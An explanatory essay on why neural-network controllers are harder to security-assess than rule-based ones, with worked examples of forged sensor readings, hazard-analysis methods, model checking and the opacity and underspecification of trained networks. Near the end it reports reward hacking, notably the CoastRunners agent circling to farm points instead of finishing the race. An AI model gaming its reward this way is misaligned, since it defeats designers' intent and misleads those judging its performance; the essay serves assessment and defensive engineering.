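# Why learned AI controllers are hard to assess for security

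## Controllers, and what a security assessment has to establish

A controller is the part of a machine, plant or vehicle that reads sensors and sets what the motors, valves or brakes do next. Engineers have traditionally written its behaviour as logic or formulas. Some controllers now in service instead use a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers that engineers tune on recorded data or through trial and error in a simulator. A security assessment has to establish what a controller will do when somebody interferes with it. An assessor can work out much of this on paper when the rules are written down, but can inspect every number in a trained network and still not know how the machine will react.

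### The closed loop

*Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a controller is connected to a physical process. Sensors measure the process and send the values to the controller, which computes new commands from them and from set points, the targets an operator has chosen. Actuators such as valves, switches and motors carry out the commands. The commands and outside disturbances change the process, and the sensors measure the change. Control engineers call the physical thing under control, such as a car, a tank or an aircraft, the plant, and they call the controller and plant together the closed loop.

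Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of a loop with a neural network in it as

next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the plant's current state (positions, speeds and so on), F(x) is its rate of change without any command, u(x) is the network's output, B converts that output into its effect on the plant, ε is a disturbance and δ is the length of the time step. The output u(x) helps to produce the next state, which is the network's next input, so a slightly wrong action also alters that input. The loop may correct the error or compound it, and an assessor cannot tell which from the controller alone.

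Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, compared 62 controllers built in Simulink, a block-diagram program that engineers use widely for control design. In 31 of them, people had derived the control law from a mathematical model or written it as conditional logic. In the other 31 a component that the study counts as learned produced the action. (Five of those use fuzzy logic, whose rules engineers often write by hand, so they are a doubtful fit.)

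Their example is the current control of an electric motor. The traditional version contains saturation blocks, which reduce any command above a limit to that limit. In the AI-enabled version, a single trained block replaces the control law. Across the sample, the AI-enabled controllers largely lacked blocks that enforce limits, although practitioners expected to find them there. The models come from public repositories, vendor examples and competition benchmarks, so controllers in products may differ. An assessor should still check for these blocks, because a limit that used to be a visible block may now be only a tendency the controller learned in training.

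### Learned controllers in use

Driverless taxis are the most visible case. The Waymo Driver operates with no human driver in the car and has covered more than 200 million miles that way, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Its networks generate a trajectory, and a separate onboard layer checks each one against physical constraints and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo says it uses that layer partly because decisions in a pure "pixels in, steering out" network are hard to understand. The checking layer also uses AI, so it needs its own assessment.

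Process plants also use learned controllers, on a smaller scale. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, reports that several of its reinforcement-learning agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, then connected them to the existing control system so that that system's safety functions still apply. In initial results, the process used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and around 5% less power, but a detailed evaluation is still under way.

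An older installation shows how a controller can move from advising to acting. At an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, reports what Yoshiro Sakura, the plant's manager for production technology, told a conference. For six months the trained model only made recommendations, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. Then it took over the valves. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, and it has now been in service for more than four years. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* also describes it as part of normal operations. Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits confine its commands, the old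 alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch it off.

Google made the same change earlier in its data centres. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes a system that began in 2016 by recommending cooling settings for people to apply and later set them directly. This matters to an assessor because, after the change, only other equipment, rather than a person, stands between a bad output and the plant.

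### A cruise control small enough to write out

None of these companies publishes its networks, so researchers work on open examples. One of the most thoroughly studied is the adaptive cruise control benchmark from ARCH, a yearly competition in which research groups run their verification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the current definition. A car follows a lead car in the same lane, and every 0.1 seconds a neural network takes in five numbers and returns the acceleration that the following car should apply.

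| Input | Where it comes from | Value at the start of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Set speed | Driver's setting | 30 m/s |
| Time gap | Setting | 1.4 s |
| Own speed | The car's speed measurement | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Distance to lead car | Radar | 79 to 100 m |
| Relative speed | Radar | Lead car 1.8 to 2.2 m/s faster |

The safe distance is 10 m plus 1.4 s times the car's own speed, which comes to 52 m at 30 m/s. In the test the lead car suddenly brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s². A specification is a precise statement of what the system must always do. Here, the actual distance must stay at or above the safe distance for the next five seconds, or 50 control decisions. This is stricter than avoiding a collision, because a gap of 51 m at 30 m/s violates the specification even though the cars have not collided.

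In another respect, the test is mild. If the following car held 30.2 m/s from the least favourable starting gap of 79 m, the gap after five seconds would be about 67 m by the benchmark's equations, well above the limit. If it accelerated at 2 m/s² instead, it would end about 47 m behind the lead car, at a speed that requires a gap of 65 m. Several tools can prove that the network passes. Such a proof rules out gross errors, such as speeding up behind a braking car, but gives little evidence of how well the network brakes. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tests a network of the same design on a harder task, in which the lead car brakes at −5 m/s² from a gap of about 60 m.

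The benchmark has a counterpart that uses no learning, MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*. It takes the same five inputs and chooses between two modes by a written rule. The car tracks the set speed if the distance is at least the safe distance, and otherwise restores the gap. Model predictive control then finds the acceleration. At every step, the software uses a model of the car to compute the best series of actions over the next few moments, and applies only the first. The designers also wrote in a limit that keeps the command between −3 and 2 m/s².

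### How the network turns readings into an action

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, introduced the benchmark and describe the network's structure. It has five hidden layers of 20 neurons each, followed by a single output. A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results together with one further number called the bias, and passes the sum through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative value with zero and leaves a positive one alone:

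output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

An engineer can set a neuron's weights by hand so that its output has a clear meaning. In one such neuron, own speed has the weight 1.4, distance has −1, the other three inputs have 0, and the bias is 10. The sum is 10 + 1.4 × speed − distance, which is the safe distance minus the actual distance. At 30 m/s with 60 m of clear road, the sum is −8 and the neuron outputs 0. With 45 m, it outputs 7, the number of metres by which the car is too close. This neuron makes the same comparison as the MathWorks mode rule.

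Each of the 20 neurons in the first layer does such a sum on the five readings, with its own weights. Each later hidden layer does the same with the 20 results from the layer before it, and the output is a final weighted sum without a ReLU. The first layer has 120 weights and biases, the other four hidden layers have 420 each, and the output has 21, so 1,821 numbers completely determine the network's behaviour. Nobody chose these numbers one by one, and nothing in training pushes a neuron towards a quantity that an engineer would recognise. The final sum also matters to an assessor because nothing in the network's structure keeps the command between −3 and 2 m/s².

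### How training sets the numbers

Training starts from arbitrary weights and changes them in many small steps, each reducing a measure of error. The most common measures come from imitation and reinforcement learning.

In imitation, a network learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing controller. The cruise-control network learned from model predictive control in this way. MathWorks' *Imitate MPC Controller for Lane Keeping Assist* applies the method to a steering controller. The engineers generate random driving states, record the steering angle that the original controller computes for each, and set aside 15% of the records for testing. They then train a network with three hidden layers of 45 neurons to match the recorded angles as closely as possible. On the test records, the typical error is 0.025 radians, or 1.4 degrees. They also simulate both controllers for 30 steps from a new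 starting state, and the two paths nearly coincide. Unlike the cruise-control network, this one has a final stage that keeps the steering angle within 60 degrees either way, whatever the weights are. MathWorks notes that the training data must cover enough of the states that the car can get into. Neither a small average error on random records nor one simulated drive shows that the data do so.

In reinforcement learning, the network learns without a teacher. It acts in a simulator, a formula rewards or penalises the results, and training adjusts the weights to favour actions that bring more reward over time. A designer of a cruise control might reward speeds near the set speed and penalise every moment spent too close to the lead car. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports on two cruise-control networks trained this way, so controllers for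 the same job can be trained either with or without a teacher. Large systems combine the two methods. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes onboard networks that learn from larger "teacher" networks too slow to run in a car, and the driving system also trains by reinforcement learning in simulation.

The training method affects what the assessor can compare the network against. If the network was trained to imitate an existing controller, the assessor can measure any disagreement between the two. A network trained by reinforcement learning may have no such reference. The reward formula describes what the designers wanted to happen, but it does not specify which action the network will take in a given situation.

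### Safety and security

Engineers and security specialists have long distinguished safety, the absence of physical harm, from security, the resistance to deliberate interference. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries, uses "safety" to mean protecting people and property from physical harm and "security" to mean keeping information confidential, unaltered and available.

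An attack on information seldom causes physical harm in an office network, but it can in a closed loop, because the controller uses the information to move the machine. If an attacker alters the radar distance, the car may speed up when it should brake. If the attacker blocks the reading, the controller has to act on an old value or on none. Even a breach of confidentiality can lead to physical harm, since someone with a copy of the 1,821 numbers can try out false readings at leisure and keep the ones that work. Eklund, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, lists the corresponding threats for robots: remote takeover, false sensor data and the disruption of communications.

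A dirty radar and an attacker can produce the same false distance, and the controller will respond identically to both because it receives only the number. The assessor, however, has to treat the two causes differently. Engineers can estimate how often faults occur and argue that a dangerous coincidence is rare enough to accept, but that argument doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately arranges the coincidence. A false reading that would do damage in one situation out of a million is negligible as a random fault, but a capable attacker would look for it.

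### The assessor's questions

A security assessment of any controller, learned or not, has to establish three things: what an attacker or a fault can change, what the controller will then do, and how bad the result can get.

Many of the things that can change are outside the controller. In the cruise-control car, they include the two radar values, the speed measurement, the driver's settings and the acceleration command on its way to the brakes. A learned controller adds the stored weights and the data or simulator used to train it. Conventional security work covers much of this list by examining who can reach each item and what protects it.

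The two kinds of controller differ in how easily an assessor can predict their responses. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s with a true gap of 45 m, and an attacker makes the radar report 60 m. Under the MathWorks rule, the assessor can see that the car will leave the gap-restoring mode and return to tracking its set speed, because 60 m exceeds the 52 m threshold. Anyone with a copy of the network can also compute the acceleration it gives for 60 m, but that result covers only one set of five input numbers. The attacker can choose any other set, and can change it every tenth of a second.

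The severity of the result depends on how long the interference lasts and what the plant does in that time. With the written limits of −3 and 2 m/s², the worst possible command differs from the best by 5 m/s², or 0.5 m/s per control period. One corrupted reading hardly matters, but two seconds of corrupted readings can leave the car up to 10 m/s faster than it should be, or somewhat less given the half-second lag in its response. The assessor can calculate this bound knowing nothing about the controller except its written limits. The network's output has no written limit, so even this crude bound takes further work.

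## How a rule-based controller is assessed, and why its reactions can be predicted

An assessor of a rule-based controller starts with its program or wiring diagram and lists everything the controller reads and commands. The assessor then traces each rule from its inputs to its output. For every input, the assessor works out what the rule will produce if the reading is missing, frozen at an old value or forged, and follows the resulting command through a valve or brake to the physical process.

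### A tank interlock in eight rows

An interlock is a rule that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. Suppose a tank's inlet valve follows this one:

open the valve = filling requested AND NOT tank full AND NOT leak detected

Each input is either yes or no, so there are eight combinations. The last column gives the valve's position if somebody inverts the "tank full" signal on its way to the controller.

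| Filling requested | Tank full | Leak detected | Valve | Valve with "tank full" inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Closed | Closed |
| No | No | Yes | Closed | Closed |
| No | Yes | No | Closed | Closed |
| No | Yes | Yes | Closed | Closed |
| Yes | No | No | Open | Closed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Closed | Closed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Closed | **Open** |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Closed | Closed |

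The inversion matters in only two rows. In one, the tank has room and filling stops early, which reduces production. In the other, the tank is full and the valve opens. If there is space for 2,400 litres between the level switch and the brim, and the pump delivers 20 litres a second, the tank overflows after two minutes.

A signal frozen at "not full" has the same effect. The effect of a missing signal depends on the wiring. If the switch sends a current when the tank is full, a cut wire gives the same reading as "not full". Engineers therefore usually wire such a switch the other way round, so that a cut wire reads as "full" and the valve closes. Falsifying several signals at once creates no new cases, because every combination the controller can receive is already a row in the table.

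### Hazard-analysis methods

Real systems have far more parts, and engineers use standard methods to avoid overlooking any. One of these, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts with the components. In NASA's guidance on FMEA for software, analysts list every way each component can fail, such as a broken sensor or an out-of-range value, and trace each failure upwards to see whether it can lead to a hazard. They also rate each failure's severity and likelihood. The method is still current, and NASA's *GSFC-HDBK-8004* (2024) sets out a version for Goddard Space Flight Center missions.

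FMEA assumes that the analyst can trace a wrong input through the controller to its output. The analyst must also decide which failures to consider together. One of NASA's sample ground rules for catastrophic hazards treats two simultaneous component failures as credible and three as not credible. Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues point out in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning* that an attack can cause faults in many components at once. A security assessor therefore has to drop the rule or show that an attacker cannot reach all three components.

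A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines how a system could deviate from what its designers intended. Under the international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a team of specialists divides the system into parts whose intended function they can define, which can be as small as one signal. The team combines a property of the part with guide words such as "more", "less", "none" and "reverse", then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. In the University of Idaho's version, "flow" and "more" give high flow. For a cruise control, "distance" and "more" give a reading that makes the road ahead look emptier than it is. The method depends on people being able to state what each part is for, which they usually can for a line of a rule-based program because somebody wrote it for a purpose.

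System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with the harm. As Leveson and Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw the system as a set of control loops and look for commands that would be unsafe in some context. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, gives the example of a computer that commands a shift into park while the vehicle is moving. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

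- The controller does not give it when the situation requires it.
- The controller gives it when it does harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The analysts then work back to possible causes. The control algorithm may be flawed, the feedback may be wrong or missing, or the controller's process model, its stored representation of the plant's state, may not match the actual state.

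This approach can find accidents in which nothing breaks, which a search for failed components would miss. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors were also expected to produce a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had written this into the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

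*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extends STPA to security as STPA-Sec. The method focuses on the system structure that would let an attack cause a loss, rather than on possible attackers. Most of the analysis stays the same, but analysts also consider whether an adversary could introduce each flaw. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* argues that the method leaves out confidentiality and gives little help in identifying information-security problems. An assessor who uses STPA-Sec therefore still needs a conventional review of who can read or copy the controller's program.

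STPA-Sec assumes that the analyst can describe the control algorithm and the process model. For the tank, the algorithm is one line and the process model is three signals.

### A forged distance in a written cruise control

The same procedure works for formulas. Consider a simpler cruise control than the MathWorks design, with one rule for following the car ahead:

a = k₁(D − D_safe) + k₂·v_rel

Here a is the commanded acceleration, D is the measured distance and v_rel is the lead car's speed minus the car's own. The safe distance D_safe is again 10 m plus 1.4 s times the car's own speed. The designer chooses the positive numbers k₁ and k₂, called gains, which determine how strongly the car responds.

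Suppose the lead car holds 30 m/s and an attacker adds 10 m to every distance reading. The following car can settle only when it matches the lead car's speed and stops accelerating. Both v_rel and a are then zero, so the measured distance must equal the safe distance of 52 m. The true distance is 10 m less, or 42 m. The assessor can calculate this before any test. The calculation ignores drag, but the result does not depend on the gains, as long as the car settles.

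With values for the gains, the assessor can also calculate how the car gets there. For k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.62, and an engine that responds at once, the true distance t seconds after the attack begins is

distance = 42 + 50·exp(−0.4t) − 40·exp(−0.5t)

The car first accelerates at 2 m/s². After about two seconds it is 1.6 m/s faster than the lead car, and then it slows. The gap is 45.5 m after five seconds and 42.6 m after ten, and it never falls below 42 m. We can use the same rule to calculate the effects of other kinds of interference, starting from the correct gap of 52 m.

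| Interference | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance reads 10 m too high | Settles at 42 m |
| Own speed reads 5 m/s too low | Settles at 45 m |
| Relative speed reads 2 m/s too high | Settles at 45.8 m |
| Distance frozen at 52 m, lead car slows to 25 m/s | Keeps closing at about 1.6 m/s and hits the lead car after about half a minute |
| Distance missing, software substitutes zero | Commands −10.4 m/s², emergency braking on an open road |

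The frozen reading is the most dangerous of these, although it is accurate at first. A constant error changes the point at which the car settles, whereas a frozen value removes the feedback that would make it settle. The rule has no instruction for a missing reading, so the assessor has to find out from the code what value the software substitutes.

### How stability margins limit the response

These predictions depend on the loop being stable, meaning that disturbances die out instead of growing. A stability margin is how far a loop can differ from its design before it becomes unstable. Engineers usually calculate two margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the response can become stronger, and the phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, expressed as a fraction of one oscillation.

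Increasing the strength never makes the idealised cruise control unstable, so the calculation finds how much lag it can tolerate. The calculation uses the oscillation that returns from one trip round the loop at its original size. This oscillation has a period of 6.8 seconds and a phase margin of 76 degrees of the 360-degree cycle, so the loop can tolerate a delay of 1.4 seconds. Adding the benchmark car's half-second engine lag reduces the tolerable delay to about 1.1 seconds.

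This is useful in a security assessment because an attacker who can't alter messages may still be able to delay them. Delaying every command by half a second makes the ride worse but leaves the loop stable. If the delay is longer than about 1.1 seconds, or eleven control periods, the car alternately surges and brakes, more strongly each time.

For a stable linear loop, one whose response is proportional to its inputs, an assessor can also bound the effect of forgeries that change over time. An attacker might be able to vary the false distance, but only within 10 m of the truth. Under the rule above, again without engine lag, each momentary error of +10 m pushes the gap in one direction, and the effect fades without swinging back. The effects of successive errors add up, so a constant error at the limit does the most harm. No sequence of forgeries within this limit can move the gap by more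 than 10 m from where it would otherwise have been.

Both results apply only while the loop behaves linearly. If the command reaches a written limit, such as the 2 m/s² in the MathWorks design, the response is no longer proportional and the assessor needs another calculation. The plant must also match the model. Leveson and Thomas treat a badly tuned controller as having an inaccurate process model, because the gains reflect assumptions about how the plant responds.

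### Checking every state of control code

A truth table doubles in length with every added yes/no input, so 30 inputs need more than a billion rows. A simple table also cannot describe a program with memory, such as one that opens a valve ten seconds after a button press. Engineers can handle both problems with model checking, in which software searches a mathematical model of the program for any reachable state that violates a specification.

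Much industrial control code runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a computer that repeats a fixed cycle. The PLC copies all its sensor signals into memory, runs the program on that copy, sends the results to the actuators, does some housekeeping and starts again, typically every 1 to 100 milliseconds (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, *ESBMC-PLC+*). Because the inputs cannot change while the program is running, a model of the program only has to describe what happens from one cycle to the next.

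Their tool lets every input take any possible value in every cycle, so its proofs cover forged and frozen signals without anyone listing them. It uses k-induction, which has two steps. First, it checks that no violation occurs in the first k cycles. Then it proves that if the specification has held for any k cycles in a row, it must hold in the next one. Together, the two steps cover an unlimited number of cycles. For a small program that controls the level in a tank, the tool proved five specifications in 51 milliseconds.

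Timers make the task much larger, since each can hold 32,768 values. A traffic-light program with eight of them has about 1.3 × 10³⁶ combinations of timer values, far too many to check one by one. A proof is still possible because the tool represents each timer's value as an unknown, as in algebra, and reasons about all possible values together. It proved the program safe in 187 milliseconds, while two other algorithms had not finished after two minutes.

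The proof covers the relation between signals and commands. A model checker can prove that the tank's valve closes whenever the level signal reads "full", whatever the other signals are. It cannot prove from the code alone that the tank never overflows, because that also depends on whether the level signal is accurate, so the assessor still has to find out who can falsify it.

Model checking is also used on real installations. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, applied it to the personnel protection system of one of its accelerators. According to *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022), the work improved the original specification and led engineers to correct bugs before the system went into operation. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar project for GSI, a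 German research centre, on the program that keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams. That program has too many possible configurations to test them all.

### Where prediction fails

The bugs that careful engineers found in safety-critical code are also evidence against assuming that rule-based controllers are predictable. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that the most common discrepancy across several CERN projects was an incomplete requirement. In one simplified example, one rule switches an output on when an "up" signal arrives, and another switches it off when a "down" signal arrives. Each rule is clear, but the requirements do not cover both signals arriving together. In that case, the rule that runs later in the code sets the output, so swapping two blocks of code would change the machine's behaviour.

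One suggested remedy is to record as an assumption that the two signals cannot occur together, if the physical construction prevents it. An attacker who can forge signals can still send both, so a security assessor has to treat such assumptions as untested and work out what the code does when they are false.

Rule-based programs can also contain parts that nobody on the project can read. Siemens supplies PLC functions whose code it keeps hidden. To include one of them in the GSI proof, the engineers ran it in a simulator, recorded its outputs and wrote about 100 lines of code that behaved the same way. Their proof depends on the hidden function also behaving like their code in situations they did not simulate.

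A proof about a model can be correct even when the model doesn't match the real system. Dantas and colleagues extended a tool whose earlier version ignored timers in programs drawn as diagrams. In its model of one traffic-light controller, the orange light never came on, and every safety specification passed because most of the program's behaviour was missing. Mertoguno and colleagues add that proofs usually compare one model with another, so they do not by themselves guarantee that the final machine code runs as expected on a particular processor.

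The plant can also behave unexpectedly. A strong gust can push a drone outside the conditions its controller was designed for, and Mertoguno and colleagues note that the drone may then become unstable even though the controller is working as intended. On ice, the cruise-control car may be unable to brake as hard as the rule commands. The assessor can still predict the command, but needs a model of tyres on ice to predict the gap.

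Attackers have defeated rule-based controllers in practice. Mertoguno and colleagues distinguish attacks that feed a controller malicious inputs from those that take over its program, and give Stuxnet as an example of the second kind. This malware, which came to light in 2010, altered the code in PLCs at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant so that they drove centrifuges at damaging speeds. An assessor could have analysed the original rules perfectly and still have been wrong about how the plant would behave, because those rules were no longer the only code controlling it. Reprogramming a controller generally requires access to the maintenance laptop or the operator's console, so both belong on the list of inputs.

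### Finding a cause and changing a rule

After an unexpected reaction, an engineer who has the rules can usually work backwards to its cause. If the tank overflowed because the controller opened the inlet valve, the only row of the table that allows this is the one where the level signal reads "not full", so the engineer knows to examine the switch and its wiring. If the cruise-control car settles at 42 m behind a car travelling at 30 m/s, there are three simple explanations under the rule: the distance reads 10 m too high, the car's own speed reads about 7 m/s too low, or the relative speed reads about 3 m/s too high. Several smaller errors could also combine, but comparing the readings with independent measurements will distinguish between these possibilities. If none of them fits, the program in the controller may not be the one on file.

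The engineer can then change one rule without disturbing the rest. Adding "AND NOT second switch full" to the tank's interlock can close the valve in more situations, but can never open it where it used to stay closed. In a large program another rule may interfere, so the engineer should run the model checker again. This took less than a fifth of a second for each ladder-diagram program that Dantas and colleagues timed.

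The engineer can also find any side effects of a change by reading the rule. Suppose the cruise control gets a new line that rejects any distance reading more than 2 m from the last accepted one and keeps the old value. This blocks a sudden forged jump of 10 m and changes nothing while readings vary smoothly, but an attacker can still raise the reading in small steps. The line also rejects the true distance when another car cuts in and suddenly shortens the gap, so the controller keeps using the old, longer distance.

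## Why a trained controller cannot be read in the same way, and what explanation methods recover

None of the 1,821 numbers in the cruise-control network is the distance at which the car starts to brake, so reading them all does not show an assessor why the car brakes. Researchers call this opacity. CISA and its partner agencies list it among the risks of using AI in industrial plants because it makes errors harder to diagnose and systems harder to audit.

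### Training works on a score

The tank interlock contains the term "NOT tank full" because somebody required the valve to stay closed when the tank is full. In training, a requirement can influence a network only through the score. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that optimising a reward by trial and error gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller.

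Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, encountered this problem with a cart that moves to keep a pole upright. They scored controllers on keeping the pole above a certain height, up to a maximum of 200. Stability also requires the pole and cart to settle after a disturbance. A simple controller they derived from a trained network scored 200, but neither it nor the network was stable.

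A requirement also has no fixed place among the weights. If we double the bias and all the weights that feed a ReLU neuron, and halve the weights on its output, the network behaves the same. It also behaves the same if two neurons in a layer swap places along with their connections. Two weight files can therefore describe the same controller and have almost no numbers in common. An engineer can compare two versions of a rule-based program and see which line has changed, but retraining a network may change nearly every weight, and the engineer can't tell from comparing them what the car will now do differently.

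### A network with three neurons

A very small network shows how the numbers produce behaviour. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the network reads only the distance D, in metres:

h₁ = max(0, 60 − D)
h₂ = max(0, 50 − D)
h₃ = max(0, 48 − D)
acceleration = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 1.5h₂ + 1.5h₃

Each neuron switches on when the distance falls below its threshold. The three thresholds divide the possible distances into four regions, each with its own linear rule.

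| Distance | Neurons that are on | Acceleration (m/s²) | Change per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 m | None | 1 | 0 |
| 50 to 60 m | h₁ | 0.1D − 5 | 0.1 |
| 48 to 50 m | h₁, h₂ | 1.6D − 80 | 1.6 |
| Below 48 m | h₁, h₂, h₃ | 0.1D − 8 | 0.1 |

The safe distance at this speed is 52 m, but the number 52 appears nowhere in the network. The command reaches zero at 50 m, so a car that settles behind the lead car will be 2 m too close. An assessor can discover this only by working out the combined effect of several weights.

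The table also shows that the command can change much more sharply at some readings than at others. When the reading drops from 58 to 56 m, the command changes by 0.2 m/s², but when it drops from 50 to 48 m, the command changes by 3.2 m/s², from holding speed to firm braking.

### From four regions to billions

With two inputs, the thresholds become lines across a plane, and three lines can divide it into seven regions. The cruise-control network has five inputs and 100 hidden neurons. Each neuron is either on or off, which gives about 10³⁰ combinations, though most of them can never occur. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) cites a tighter estimate for untrained networks, whose average number of regions is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. For this network, that is 100⁵,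 or ten billion.

In each region r, the network reduces to one linear rule:

output = W_r·x + b_r

To find W_r, we delete the neurons that are off and multiply the layers' remaining weight matrices together. If all the neurons are on, the coefficient for distance is the sum of 20⁵ (3.2 million) products of six weights each, one product for every path from the distance input to the output. Nearly all the network's weights affect how strongly the car responds to distance, which the single gain k₁ determines in the written cruise control. Changing one of these weights alters the rule in many regions at once.

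Control engineers also use different linear rules for different conditions, so that alone does not make a controller hard to read. In a method called gain scheduling, they choose a few operating regions, with boundaries where the plant's behaviour changes, and set the gains for each. Training seems to match boundaries to behaviour only weakly. Cohan and colleagues trained networks of 32 to 192 neurons to move simulated bodies, and for a running robot they counted the boundaries crossed along the trained controller's path. Before training, when its weights were random, the network already had about two-thirds as many crossings along the same path.

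An assessor can still calculate the exact rule for any one reading. Cohan and colleagues also calculate every boundary that a straight line through the input space crosses, so an assessor could find everywhere the rule changes as the distance falls from 79 m to 40 m with the other four inputs fixed. The result applies only to those fixed values, and an attacker may be able to choose different ones.

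### Equal scores and different behaviour

Now add a fourth neuron to the small network, h₄ = max(0, 46 − D), and change the last line:

acceleration = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 1.5h₂ + 3h₃ − 1.5h₄

Compare it with a network that has only the first neuron, where acceleration = 1 − 0.1h₁.

| Distance | One neuron | Four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 45 m | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 48 m | −0.2 | **−3.2** |
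| 50 m | 0 | 0 |
| 55 m | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two networks give the same output for every reading except those between 46 and 50 m. If the training and test data contain no readings in that range, both networks get the same score, and nothing in training favours one over the other. A tester who tries every fifth metre will also miss the difference.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (data of the same kind as the training data, set aside for testing). They trained image, language and medical models several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The models scored alike on held-out data but differed on tests designed to probe particular behaviour.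 A mismatch between training and use therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the failures, because it should have made all the models fail in the same way.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found the same problem in controllers in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. Their simulated taxi has to complete five passenger trips without running out of fuel. They calculated the best action for every situation and trained 100 networks, each from a different seed, to imitate it. They then used a model checker to work out each network's complete behaviour, including every chance event. Over the five trips, 82 of the networks behaved identically and always succeeded.

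They then took five of these controllers and asked for more trips. The table gives the exact probability of completing them all.

| Controller | 5 trips | 6 trips | 7 trips | 8 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.875 | 0.18 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

The longer task was possible, since the best strategy completes even ten trips with certainty. No test within the original task could have distinguished the five controllers, because they provably behaved the same there. Letting the controllers vote on each action helped for up to seven trips but failed at eight.

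Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, because each training run gathers its own experience. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that this makes safety validation unreliable, since an apparent improvement after a change may be due to luck in the new run. They reduce the variation by making the controller act more randomly where its value estimates are uncertain. The controller chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is its estimate of the reward from that action and a higher temperature α makes the choice more random. Suppose the controller from one run values two actions at 1 and 0, and the controller from another values them at 0 and 1. At a temperature of 0.1, they almost always choose opposite actions. At 10, the first controller chooses the first action 52% of the time and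 the second chooses it 48% of the time.

A single run has no access to the estimates of other runs, so the method trains two estimators side by side and raises the temperature where they disagree. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it cut the divergence between runs by up to a factor of 100 without lowering final performance, though training needed somewhat more data. This would help an assessor who has to approve a retrained controller, although agreement between runs doesn't make their shared behaviour correct.

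### Surprising actions that are right, and some that are wrong

A non-intuitive output is an action that a competent engineer or operator would not have expected. For example, in DeepMind's account of the Google cooling system, a data-centre operator reported that the controller had learned to take advantage of winter conditions by producing colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The water was too cold by the standards of previous human practice, but the controller served the system's purpose better than the people before it had.

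OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the designers assumed that a high score would mean racing well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average about 20% more than human players.

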